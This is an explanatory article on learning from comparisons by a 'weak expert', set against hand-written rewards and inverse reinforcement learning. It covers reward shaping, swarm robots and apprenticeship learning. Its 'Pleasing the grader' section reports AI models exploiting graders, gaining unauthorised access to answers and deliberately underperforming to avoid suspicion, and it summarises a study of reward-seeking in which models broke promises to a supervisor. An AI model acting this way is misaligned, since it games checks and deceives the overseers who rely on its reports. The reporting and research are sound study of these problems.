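# Learning from a weak expert who can only compare behaviours, and how it differs from hand-designed rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

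## What can a weak expert do, and what can she not do?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. A person has to give the program a goal, usually by writing a rule that awards points, which the program learns to collect as many of as it can. She can also perform the task herself and let the program learn from the recording. Preference-based reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2011, requires less of her. The program makes two attempts, and she says which was better. Its best-known descendant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots. The early papers dealt mostly with robots, and with people who could neither write the rule nor perform the task.

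### States, policies and returns

The *agent* is the robot or program that acts. At every step it is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It picks an *action*, which determines the next state, sometimes together with chance. For example, a robot might move along a row of ten states, numbered 1 to 10. It starts in state 1 and should reach state 10, and at each step it can move one place left or right.

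A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. "Always go right" and "go right nine times out of ten" are both policies. A *trajectory* is the record of one run of a policy: the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. A policy that involves chance can produce a different trajectory on every run. The expert watches trajectories. The policy may be a neural network with thousands of weights, and she would learn almost nothing about how the agent will behave by reading them.

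A *reward function* gives a number to each state, or to each state together with an action. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the state after one step and so on, and r(s) for the reward of state s. The return is then

r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + γ³·r(s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The discount has two purposes, according to Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the paper that made the case for learning from comparisons in swarm robotics. It keeps the total finite however long the run lasts, and it favours collecting rewards early. Since runs differ, the return of a policy is the average over the trajectories it produces, and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average.

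Suppose state 10 is worth 1, every other state is worth 0, γ is 0.9, and the run ends when the robot reaches state 10. A robot that goes straight there needs nine steps and earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it takes one step back along the way, it needs eleven steps and earns about 0.31. A robot that moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever earns nothing.

### Three kinds of guidance

A person who wants the robot at state 10 can write a reward, give a demonstration or compare attempts.

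With a *hand-designed reward*, she writes the reward function before training. For the row of states, she might write "1 in state 10, 0 everywhere else". In general, she must be able to assign a number to any state the agent might reach. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) sets two conditions on those numbers. The behaviour that collects the most reward must be the one she wanted, and an algorithm must be able to find it, at least approximately, with the available computing power. So she needs to know the task and something about how learning algorithms search.

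In a *demonstration*, she produces a good trajectory herself. In the row, she takes the controls and presses "right" nine times. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such trajectories, assuming they are optimal or nearly so. *Apprenticeship learning* uses them to obtain a policy about as good as hers, often by inferring a reward first. She no longer has to assign any numbers, but she must be able to do the task herself using the robot's body. This is hard with a robot arm that has many joints. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* that the user has to specify the gripper's position and the whole arm's posture at each moment, and keep them consistent in space and time.

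With a *comparison*, the robot demonstrates the behaviours, and the expert only needs to recognise progress. For example, if one run reaches state 4 and another reaches state 7, she says that the run to state 7 was better.

People can often recognise something they could not produce. The 2015 slides by Sebag and colleagues compare this to translation, where putting a text into a foreign language takes vocabulary and grammar, but a reader going the other way can often guess from context. Christiano and colleagues (2017) applied the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted it to cover tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". *PrefO2O* (2026) starts from much the same premise, describing comparisons as often easier to give than demonstrations because they take only a relative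 judgment and no precise guidance on actions.

How much easier comparisons are for real people is less certain. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) described preference learning as "allegedly" less demanding than inverse reinforcement learning. In his 2024 talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour observed that most research in the field still used simulated users. Experiments with simulated users don't measure how hard the task is for people, so the claim that comparing is the easiest of the three jobs rests mainly on an argument about what each job requires a person to know. That argument is good, but it leaves out the effort of watching the runs.

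### Two inabilities

A *weak expert* is a person who lacks two particular abilities.

A weak expert can look at two whole behaviours and tell which is better. She cannot produce a good solution, either by steering the agent through the task or by writing down a policy. She also cannot say how good a single state or action from the middle of a run is. Other people may have only one of these limitations. A cyclist can ride well but could not score the angle of the handlebars at a given instant. A physiotherapist may spot the exact moment a patient's step goes wrong but cannot take the step for the patient.

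If the expert receives each state as the robot does, as a list of sensor readings with no state number, she can't tell whether that state is a good one to be in. But if she watches two complete runs from across the room, she can easily say which one got further. Her inability to judge single states looks artificial in the row of ten states because those states are numbered, and anyone can see that state 7 is better than state 4.

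Some comparisons are beyond her for the same reason. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts comparisons by what they demand of the expert. To give a useful answer about which of two actions is better in a given state, she must know how things will turn out in the long run after each, which is close to knowing how to do the task. Comparing two states is slightly easier, although she still has to estimate how well the agent will do from each. Comparing two trajectories is "arguably" the least demanding, because she can see the outcome. The survey adds that both trajectories should start from the same state, as otherwise nobody can tell whether she preferred the behaviour or just the better starting state.

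The weak expert still knows what results she wants. *APRIL*, by Akrour and colleagues, describes her as "a knowledgeable person, only able to judge and rank".

An expert's weakness limits which questions she can answer, and is separate from noise, which is how often she gets an answerable question wrong. In a 2013 talk, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag made this distinction when listing what different kinds of reinforcement learning need: a reward function, an expert who demonstrates optimal behaviour, a knowledgeable teacher, or a teacher who is knowledgeable and only "moderately reliable". The knowledgeable teacher is the weak expert with perfect judgment. The moderately reliable one also makes mistakes, mostly when two behaviours are close in quality or when both are so bad that she stops caring.

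*Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, models the expert's mistakes without reference to whether she could do the task herself. The chance of a wrong verdict is one half when two behaviours are equally good, and it falls linearly to zero as the gap in their value grows to a threshold. A higher threshold means a less reliable expert. A weak expert can therefore be more accurate than a strong one, as when a passenger who has never driven always picks the smoother ride, while a champion driver makes mistakes because she is bored by the fiftieth clip.

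The vocabulary of the early papers slightly blurs the difference between judging behaviour and performing the task. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) use "competence" to describe the size of the user's errors, not her skill at the task. They also note that her verdicts may agree with one another and still fail to match her goal, and that a machine cannot detect this mismatch from the verdicts alone.

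### Why swarm robots

The goal of swarm robotics is to get dependable work from many small, possibly unreliable robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag use it as a case where the usual forms of guidance are unavailable in principle, so training the expert further would not provide them.

A person may want a swarm of robots to spread out over an arena. But each robot acts on its own sensors, and the goal for the group does not determine what one robot should do when it meets a wall or another robot. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a given task. Since nobody knows the right behaviour for the individual, nobody can write a reward that scores its separate states.

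The expert cannot demonstrate the behaviour either, because she does not know it. She also "can hardly impersonate the swarm robot", since she would have to act on the readings of a few infrared sensors and play every robot in the group.

Simulation is of limited use for training a robot swarm, because the computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between real robots make the results unreliable. The robots therefore need to practise in real runs, which a person can watch. She can see that the swarm did better this time than last time, even if she can't say which robot deserves the credit. The robots also show her only movements they can make, whereas a human teacher has different joints and senses and may demonstrate a movement that the robot cannot make.

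Swarms motivated this work, but the 2011 paper's experiments used one robot in a maze and a pair of robots that shared a policy, and Sebag and colleagues still listed swarms as future work in the 2013 talk. The reasoning also applies without a swarm. As Akrour put it in 2024, demonstrations are useful for automating tasks that people already know how to solve, but they leave the machine little room to find a new solution.

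### From scoring to ranking

A person who cannot produce a good trajectory may still be able to improve a bad one, which is a middle ground between performing a task and only judging it. Learning from such improvements is called *co-active learning*. Jain and colleagues tried it on a two-armed Baxter robot doing grocery checkout, where a good movement keeps knives away from people and doesn't pass heavy items over fragile ones. The robot plans several trajectories and ranks them by its current estimate of what the user likes. The user either lets it carry out the top one or corrects it. She can click on the first trajectory in the list that beats the top one, or take hold of the arm and move a single point of the path, for instance where the knife comes too close to a flower. She never shows the robot the best trajectory. The robot learns only that her version is better than its own, so every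 correction is also a comparison. In the row of ten states, an example of a correction is the user nudging the robot on to state 5 after it stops at state 4.

In 2014, Akrour and colleagues ranked the levels of expertise from highest to lowest and listed what the agent has to do at each one. In the table, *utility estimate* means the learner's current model of how much the expert values a behaviour.

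| What the expert must do | Kind of learning | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Give a reward to any state | Standard reinforcement learning | Compute the best policy for those rewards |
| Demonstrate a solution | Inverse reinforcement learning | Imitate the demonstration, exactly or with variations; in some versions, form a utility estimate and optimise it |
| Correct and improve the agent's attempt | Co-active learning | Form a utility estimate and produce a near-optimal attempt according to it |
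| Rank two attempts | Preference-based reinforcement learning | Form a utility estimate, and choose attempts whose ranking will teach it the most |

Going down the table, the expert does less of the work and the machine does more. The biggest change is between correcting and ranking, where the machine takes over exploration, the search for behaviours that nobody has tried yet. If everything the robot proposes is poor, an expert who can correct it can explore herself by pushing its arm somewhere better. If she can only rank, she can say which of two poor attempts is better, but the agent has to find a good one. The agent must therefore generate candidates and, because her patience is limited, choose which ones to show her. In their 2015 slides, Sebag and colleagues added that an agent learning from rankings must also allow for the expert's mistakes.

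Practical experience gives some support to the idea that people err more when they have to contribute more, as they do when correcting a behaviour rather than ranking behaviours. *POLAR* (2022), a software toolbox for tuning robots such as walking exoskeletons to their users, accepts both kinds of feedback. It treats a suggested correction as a preference for the suggestion over what the user has just tried. *POLAR* recommends setting the assumed noise higher for suggestions than for plain comparisons, but this advice is based on experience and comes without a measurement of the difference.

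Writing a reward ranks above demonstrating, in the top row, because a reward that guides the agent along the way has to be right about the states in between, and writing one takes considerable expertise in both the problem and reinforcement learning. A reward on the goal alone is easy to write. In the ten-state example it is just "1 in state 10", and demonstrating is hardly more trouble. But with such a reward the agent may wander for a very long time before it reaches the goal, a problem Sebag and colleagues call a needle in a haystack.

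## Why is a reward hard to write by hand?

The designer of a reward must use one set of numbers both to define the task and to make it learnable. Numbers that are good for one of these purposes are often bad for the other.

The first job can go wrong even when the goal is easy to state. Wirth and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward once all the dirt is gone. The robot detects dirt only through its camera, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Collecting the reward without doing the intended task is usually called *reward hacking*.

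### Sparse and shaped rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero almost everywhere. In the row of ten states, the designer might give the robot 3 for entering state 10 and nothing for any other step. This describes the task exactly, but the robot learns nothing from it until it first reaches state 10. If the robot picks left or right at random, and stays where it is when it tries to go left from state 1, it needs 90 steps on average to reach the goal. In a row of a hundred states, it needs 9,900.

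A *shaped* reward adds bonuses along the way. Every route to state 10 passes through state 5, so the designer might add a bonus of 1 each time the robot enters state 5. The random robot reaches state 5 after 20 steps on average, so it gets a reward to learn from much sooner.

But the bonus changes which behaviour is best. Let the discount factor be 0.95, and let the reward for the first step count in full, the reward for the second step count 0.95 times, and so on. A robot that goes straight to the goal enters state 5 on its fourth step and state 10 on its ninth. Its return is

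0.95³ + 3·0.95⁸ ≈ 0.86 + 1.99 = 2.85

A robot that goes to state 5 and then steps back and forth between states 4 and 5 collects the bonus on its fourth step, its sixth, its eighth and so on forever. Its return is

0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + 0.95⁷ + … = 0.95³ / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 8.79

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal, and a better learning algorithm will only find the loop more reliably.

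The designer could make the goal worth more. Heading for state 10 becomes the better choice once the goal is worth about 12 with a discount factor of 0.95, or about 52 with a discount factor of 0.99. She could also give the bonus only on the first visit to state 5, but then the reward depends on the robot's past, so she has to include in the state description whether the robot has already been there.

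Loops like this also occur in real experiments. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without changing the best policy. The method is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which will usually be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, she adds this bonus to the ordinary reward:

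F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. For example, suppose state 5 has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0. The robot earns 0.95 for entering state 5 and loses 1 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so the discount shrinks it to 0.95 and the two cancel. Stepping back and forth forever earns nothing, and going straight to the goal earns 1.99, the same as with no bonus.

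The cancelling works for any choice of potentials. When we add up the bonuses of a whole run, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount. If the designer gives the final state a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

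This solves the loop problem, but the designer still needs to choose good potentials. The ideal potential of a state is the highest return an agent can get from there, as Klassen (2016) explains in course slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In the row of states, a robot with these potentials would take an immediate loss for each step left and none for each step right, so it would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew the highest return from every state would already have solved the task.

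In practice, the designer has to estimate the potential. Klassen describes one test problem on a grid where an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The number of steps remaining is estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. To write it, the designer must know where the goal is, how to measure the distance to it and how reliably the agent moves.

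Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, adding these bonuses has the same effect on learning as using the potentials to set the learner's initial estimates of future return. A poor potential therefore does no permanent harm, because experience can correct those estimates, though this may take a long time. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that how much a good potential helps depends on the estimates the learner starts with and on the rewards the task itself provides.

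Potential-based shaping helps only with the second job. It preserves whatever the original reward made best, including a mistake.

### The price of a death

In some tasks the designer has to put a number on something that people do not normally measure. In 2009, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated patients. Their reward combined tumour size, the patient's wellbeing and survival, and required four thresholds and eight scores. A patient's death scored −60. Zhao and colleagues noted that the choice of these numbers strongly influenced the results.

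Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used a score of −60 for a patient's death as their example of an arbitrary reward. This score implies that one extra percentage point of risk of death is worth 0.6 points of improvement in the tumour or in wellbeing. A doctor might well refuse to name such a rate, but the algorithm can't run without one. Making death infinitely bad doesn't help, because infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, as Wirth and colleagues point out. Every treatment carries some risk of death, so all of them would have an average return of minus infinity, and none would be better than another.

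Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. A course the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course is better when its highest toxicity and final tumour size are both no worse than the other's. In all other cases, the rule does not rank the two courses. A program applied this rule to trial runs on 1,000 simulated patients, who received one of four doses each month for six months. It learned which dose to prefer depending on the patient's condition. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy led to a lower death rate than giving any one of the four doses every month or choosing doses at random.

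This shows that a program can learn a sensible treatment without a numerical penalty for death. It does not show that the numerical reward leads to worse treatment, since the learned policy was compared only with fixed and random doses. The rule also sets an implicit penalty for death. To choose between two doses, the program counted how many of ten paired runs each one won, and a death counted as one lost run, the same as a slightly larger tumour with slightly higher toxicity.

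### Thirty experts and a small game

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, who each had an hour to design a reward function.

The task was a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The experts had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and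 its settings.

Booth and colleagues checked each reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy with the best one for the real goal. Even in this very simple world, 83% of the experts had written a reward that led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, and only 47% had written one that did so when the two were in opposite corners.

The main cause was the same as for the loop at state 5. Most experts (83%) scored each condition by how good they thought it was. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent adds up its rewards over the whole run, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up.

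A reward found by trial and error is also fitted to the algorithm the designer uses. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the game with one algorithm and ranked them by how well the agent did at the real goal. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the experts, 22 had tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had dropped a reward that did much better than the one they chose with at least one of three standard algorithms.

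The study covers a single game, and professional engineers with weeks to spend might do better. However, the game's goal was unusually easy to write as a sparse reward, 1 for each step without hunger. Every algorithm the experts could choose was able to learn from that reward, yet 97% of the experts added shaping.

### Goals that no reward can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed by the standard kind of reward, however carefully it is written. The standard theory uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

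One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, so the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose a reward makes all four optimal. Then in any given square, each of the four directions is an optimal move. But a robot that makes an optimal move in every square is following an optimal policy, so a robot that turns at every square does just as well as one that goes straight. The reward cannot favour consistency because it applies to one step at a time. As with the bonus for a first visit to state 5, the designer can get around this by adding memory to the state, here the direction of the robot's first move.

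These impossible tasks also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Random sets are weak evidence of how often the problem arises for tasks that people care about.

In the same paper, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. But to use it, the designer must supply a complete model of a finite environment and state exactly which behaviours are acceptable or how they rank. The designer must also know which environment the agent will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

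The result also applies to learning from comparisons. An expert may rank trajectories in a way that no Markov reward can reproduce, and a method that turns her comparisons into rewards for single steps can't reproduce such a ranking either.

### Letting a program check the answer

Hand-written rewards work best where a program can check the result. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts a problem and a program checks whether it succeeded. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics question with the known one, run tests on code, or check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. In 2025 and 2026, this training has been central to building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

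Early results showed how effective it could be. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs that Lean accepted, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. Its score on a set of American competition problems rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training.

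A check of this kind is a sparse reward, but a language model can learn from it because the model has already learned a great deal from text and sometimes gets the answer right. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts, then 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the reward is as useless as it was to the robot wandering at random.

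Like the weak expert, the person who writes the check judges only whole attempts, so she doesn't need to know how to solve the problem or how good an intermediate step is. But she needs a goal that a program can test for. No test suite can check whether an essay is tactful, and Akrour and colleagues had no formula for what a single robot in a swarm should do.

### Pleasing the grader

A check can differ from the goal, just as a bonus can. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, and a model may be able to read or change the tests. The proof checker Lean is much harder to exploit, but it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the intended claim.

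Recent models do exploit such gaps. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect several cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. Anthropic described a case in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

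A more general worry is that training teaches a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call *reward-seeking*. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output, and it may be a checking program or a model trained on human comparisons. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that aims for reward acts just like one that aims to do the task.

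To separate the two, they changed what the model believed about the grader by further training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse these roles. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

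They ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and compared four versions from the same run. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on some sets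 and uncertain on others. Training made little difference when the conflict did not involve the grader.

These were unreleased versions of one model with false beliefs implanted in them, so the percentages do not measure how often the public o3 breaks promises. They are better evidence of the direction of change. In this run, more training on rewards made the model more sensitive to the grader's wishes.

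The usual way to fix a flawed reward is to add training tasks in which the reward and the real goal favour different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will be enough here. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well on the added tasks, so training on them creates no pressure to change it.

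## What does inverse reinforcement learning ask of the demonstrator?

A person who cannot write a good reward may still be able to do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from her demonstrations, and the robot can then pursue that reward in situations she never showed it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. Both could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward for "driving well", which would need exact weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and so on. Copying a recorded drive move by move would not work either, because the traffic is different each time.

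### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as finding a reward function under which a demonstrator's known policy is optimal in a given environment. If the demonstrator goes right in all ten states, the reward must make going right at least as good as going left in each one, which gives one inequality per state. The inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, so a computer can solve them quickly.

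These constraints have too many solutions. A reward of 1 in state 10 and 0 elsewhere satisfies them all, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere, because all policies then have the same return and hers is as optimal as any other. Requiring her policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward, but still allows a reward of one millionth in state 10. Potential-based shaping adds further solutions, because someone who sees only the best behaviour cannot tell whether the demonstrator was receiving the bonuses. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, though demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can narrow the choice.

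Ng and Russell therefore chose among the solutions by looking for the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over the states. They also preferred small rewards, since otherwise multiplying every reward by a thousand would widen the gap, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. But in some environments every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to widen, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) point out in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*.

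### Guessing weights and solving for a policy

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy about as good as the demonstrator's rather than the true reward, which is harder to find.

The designer first lists *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state. In the driving example, one feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 during a collision. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k such features:

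r(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)

The designer does not need to know the weights. For any policy π, we can add up each feature over a run, with the usual discount, and average over many runs. The resulting k numbers are the policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π). The return of the policy is then

w·μ(π) = w₁·μ₁(π) + w₂·μ₂(π) + … + w_k·μ_k(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return whatever the weights are. So the robot can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing what she wants, as long as it matches her feature expectations, μ_E. The algorithm works towards this in a loop:

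1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations, pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no larger than a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end there is a list of policies. A person can look through them and choose one. Alternatively, a program can mix them, drawing one policy at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average feature expectations come within ε of hers. The return of the mixture is then within ε of hers too:

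|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the second because Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that ‖w‖ is at most 1.

They proved that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of states. They also derived a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a highest possible return of 10, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of coming within 1 of the demonstrator's return.

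In practice, far fewer demonstrations are enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. A handful of demonstrations brought the robot's return close to the demonstrator's. A program that copied her action in squares where it had seen her act, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

For the driving test, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced all five. The inferred weight on collisions was −0.08 for careful driving and +0.23 for trying to hit as many cars as possible. The weights are less reliable than the behaviour, though. When the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the weight on collisions came out slightly positive, which would mean the driver slightly preferred to collide.

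### A demonstrator who turns back

The bound limits how much better the apprentice can do than the expert, as well as how much worse. Syed and Schapire write in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the apprentice will do "almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly".

Suppose the demonstrator wants the robot to reach state 10, but she can't see past state 6 and turns back every time she reaches it. Her run is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 and so on. Each state has its own feature, which is 1 when the robot is in that state, and the discount factor is 0.9. The feature expectations are the discounted time spent in each state. The starting policy is "always go left", which keeps the robot in state 1.

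| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 3.45 | 3.11 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred weight | −0.88 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0 |

The weights in the bottom row are the demonstrator's numbers minus the starting policy's, scaled to length 1. The best policy for these weights is to go right as far as state 5 and then alternate between states 5 and 6. The demonstrator did the same, so the margin drops to zero and the loop stops after one round. The guarantee holds because the robot's return equals the demonstrator's, but both returns are zero for the goal she had in mind.

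The inferred reward for state 10 is zero because neither the demonstrator nor the starting policy ever went there. State 1 has a large negative reward only because the starting policy happened to stay there. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes such a reward as a classifier that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from everything the robot has tried so far. The robot then looks for behaviour that would be classified as the demonstrator's.

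The outcome changes if the designer chooses a different feature. Suppose the only feature is the state number divided by 10, and a robot in state 10 can stay there. The demonstrator's feature expectation is now 4.41, and the starting policy's is 1.00. The loop infers a positive weight, and the best policy for that weight goes right to state 10, with a feature expectation of 6.51. The demonstrator's value lies between those of the two policies, so no weight can make her better than both, and the loop stops.

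A person who looked at these two policies would choose the one that reaches state 10, and the robot would do better than its demonstrator. A program that mixed the two policies to match the demonstrator would send the robot to state 10 in 62% of runs and leave it in state 1 in the rest. Judging finished behaviours is the weak expert's job, and Abbeel and Ng also relied on it in all their driving experiments, where someone chose the final policy by inspection.

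### Choosing by maximum entropy

That mixture makes the same average progress as the demonstrator but behaves nothing like her. Many policies usually match the demonstrator's feature expectations. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among them, called *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and their method picks the distribution over runs that has the highest entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* justifies this choice as the one that makes the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

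In an environment without chance, the result has a simple form, which Songhwai Oh gives in a lecture on robot learning:

P(run) = (1/Z)·exp(θ·f(run))

Here f(run) is the list of feature totals for the run, θ is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The run's reward is θ·f(run). Two runs with equal reward are equally likely, and a run whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. So the demonstrator does not always have to take the best route, as long as she takes better routes more often than worse ones.

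Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis observe, however, that a policy learned in this way will almost certainly be neither much better nor much worse than the demonstrator's. In the parking example from the McGill University lecture, a car that learned from sloppy demonstrations parked sloppily.

### Features, a simulator and a similar body

The demonstrator's skill is only part of what the method needs. Akrour and colleagues list three differences between inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning.

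One difference between inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning is where the information comes from. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstration as better than every policy the robot produces, so each round of the loop is in effect a comparison whose result is fixed in advance. If the robot in the row of states had reached state 10, the loop would have recorded that run as worse than turning back at state 6. In preference learning, the expert judges a run after seeing it.

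Inverse reinforcement learning also differs in the computing it requires. In each round, the program must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for its new guess at the weights. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for each driving style. This is practical with a simulator or a model of what each action leads to, but with a swarm of real robots, every guess would mean another round of physical training. Akrour and colleagues search for better policies directly, without such a model.

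They also point out that inverse reinforcement learning depends on informative features, such as the agent's speed or whether it has just bumped into a pedestrian. In the row of states, the choice of features determined whether the loop found the way to the goal. Someone therefore has to know in advance which aspects of a state might matter, and nobody knows this for a robot in a swarm.

The demonstrator must also be able to act with a body like the robot's. Abbeel and Ng assume in their proofs that the demonstrator and the learner have the same environment and the same actions, and in their driving test the demonstrator drove the simulated car that the program would later control. With a physical robot, the demonstrator might instead perform the task with her own body while a camera records her. But she can bend her wrist to reach around a shelf, and a robot arm with a stiff wrist may have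 no movement with similar feature expectations. Then the loop may never bring the margin below ε, and the guarantee no longer applies.

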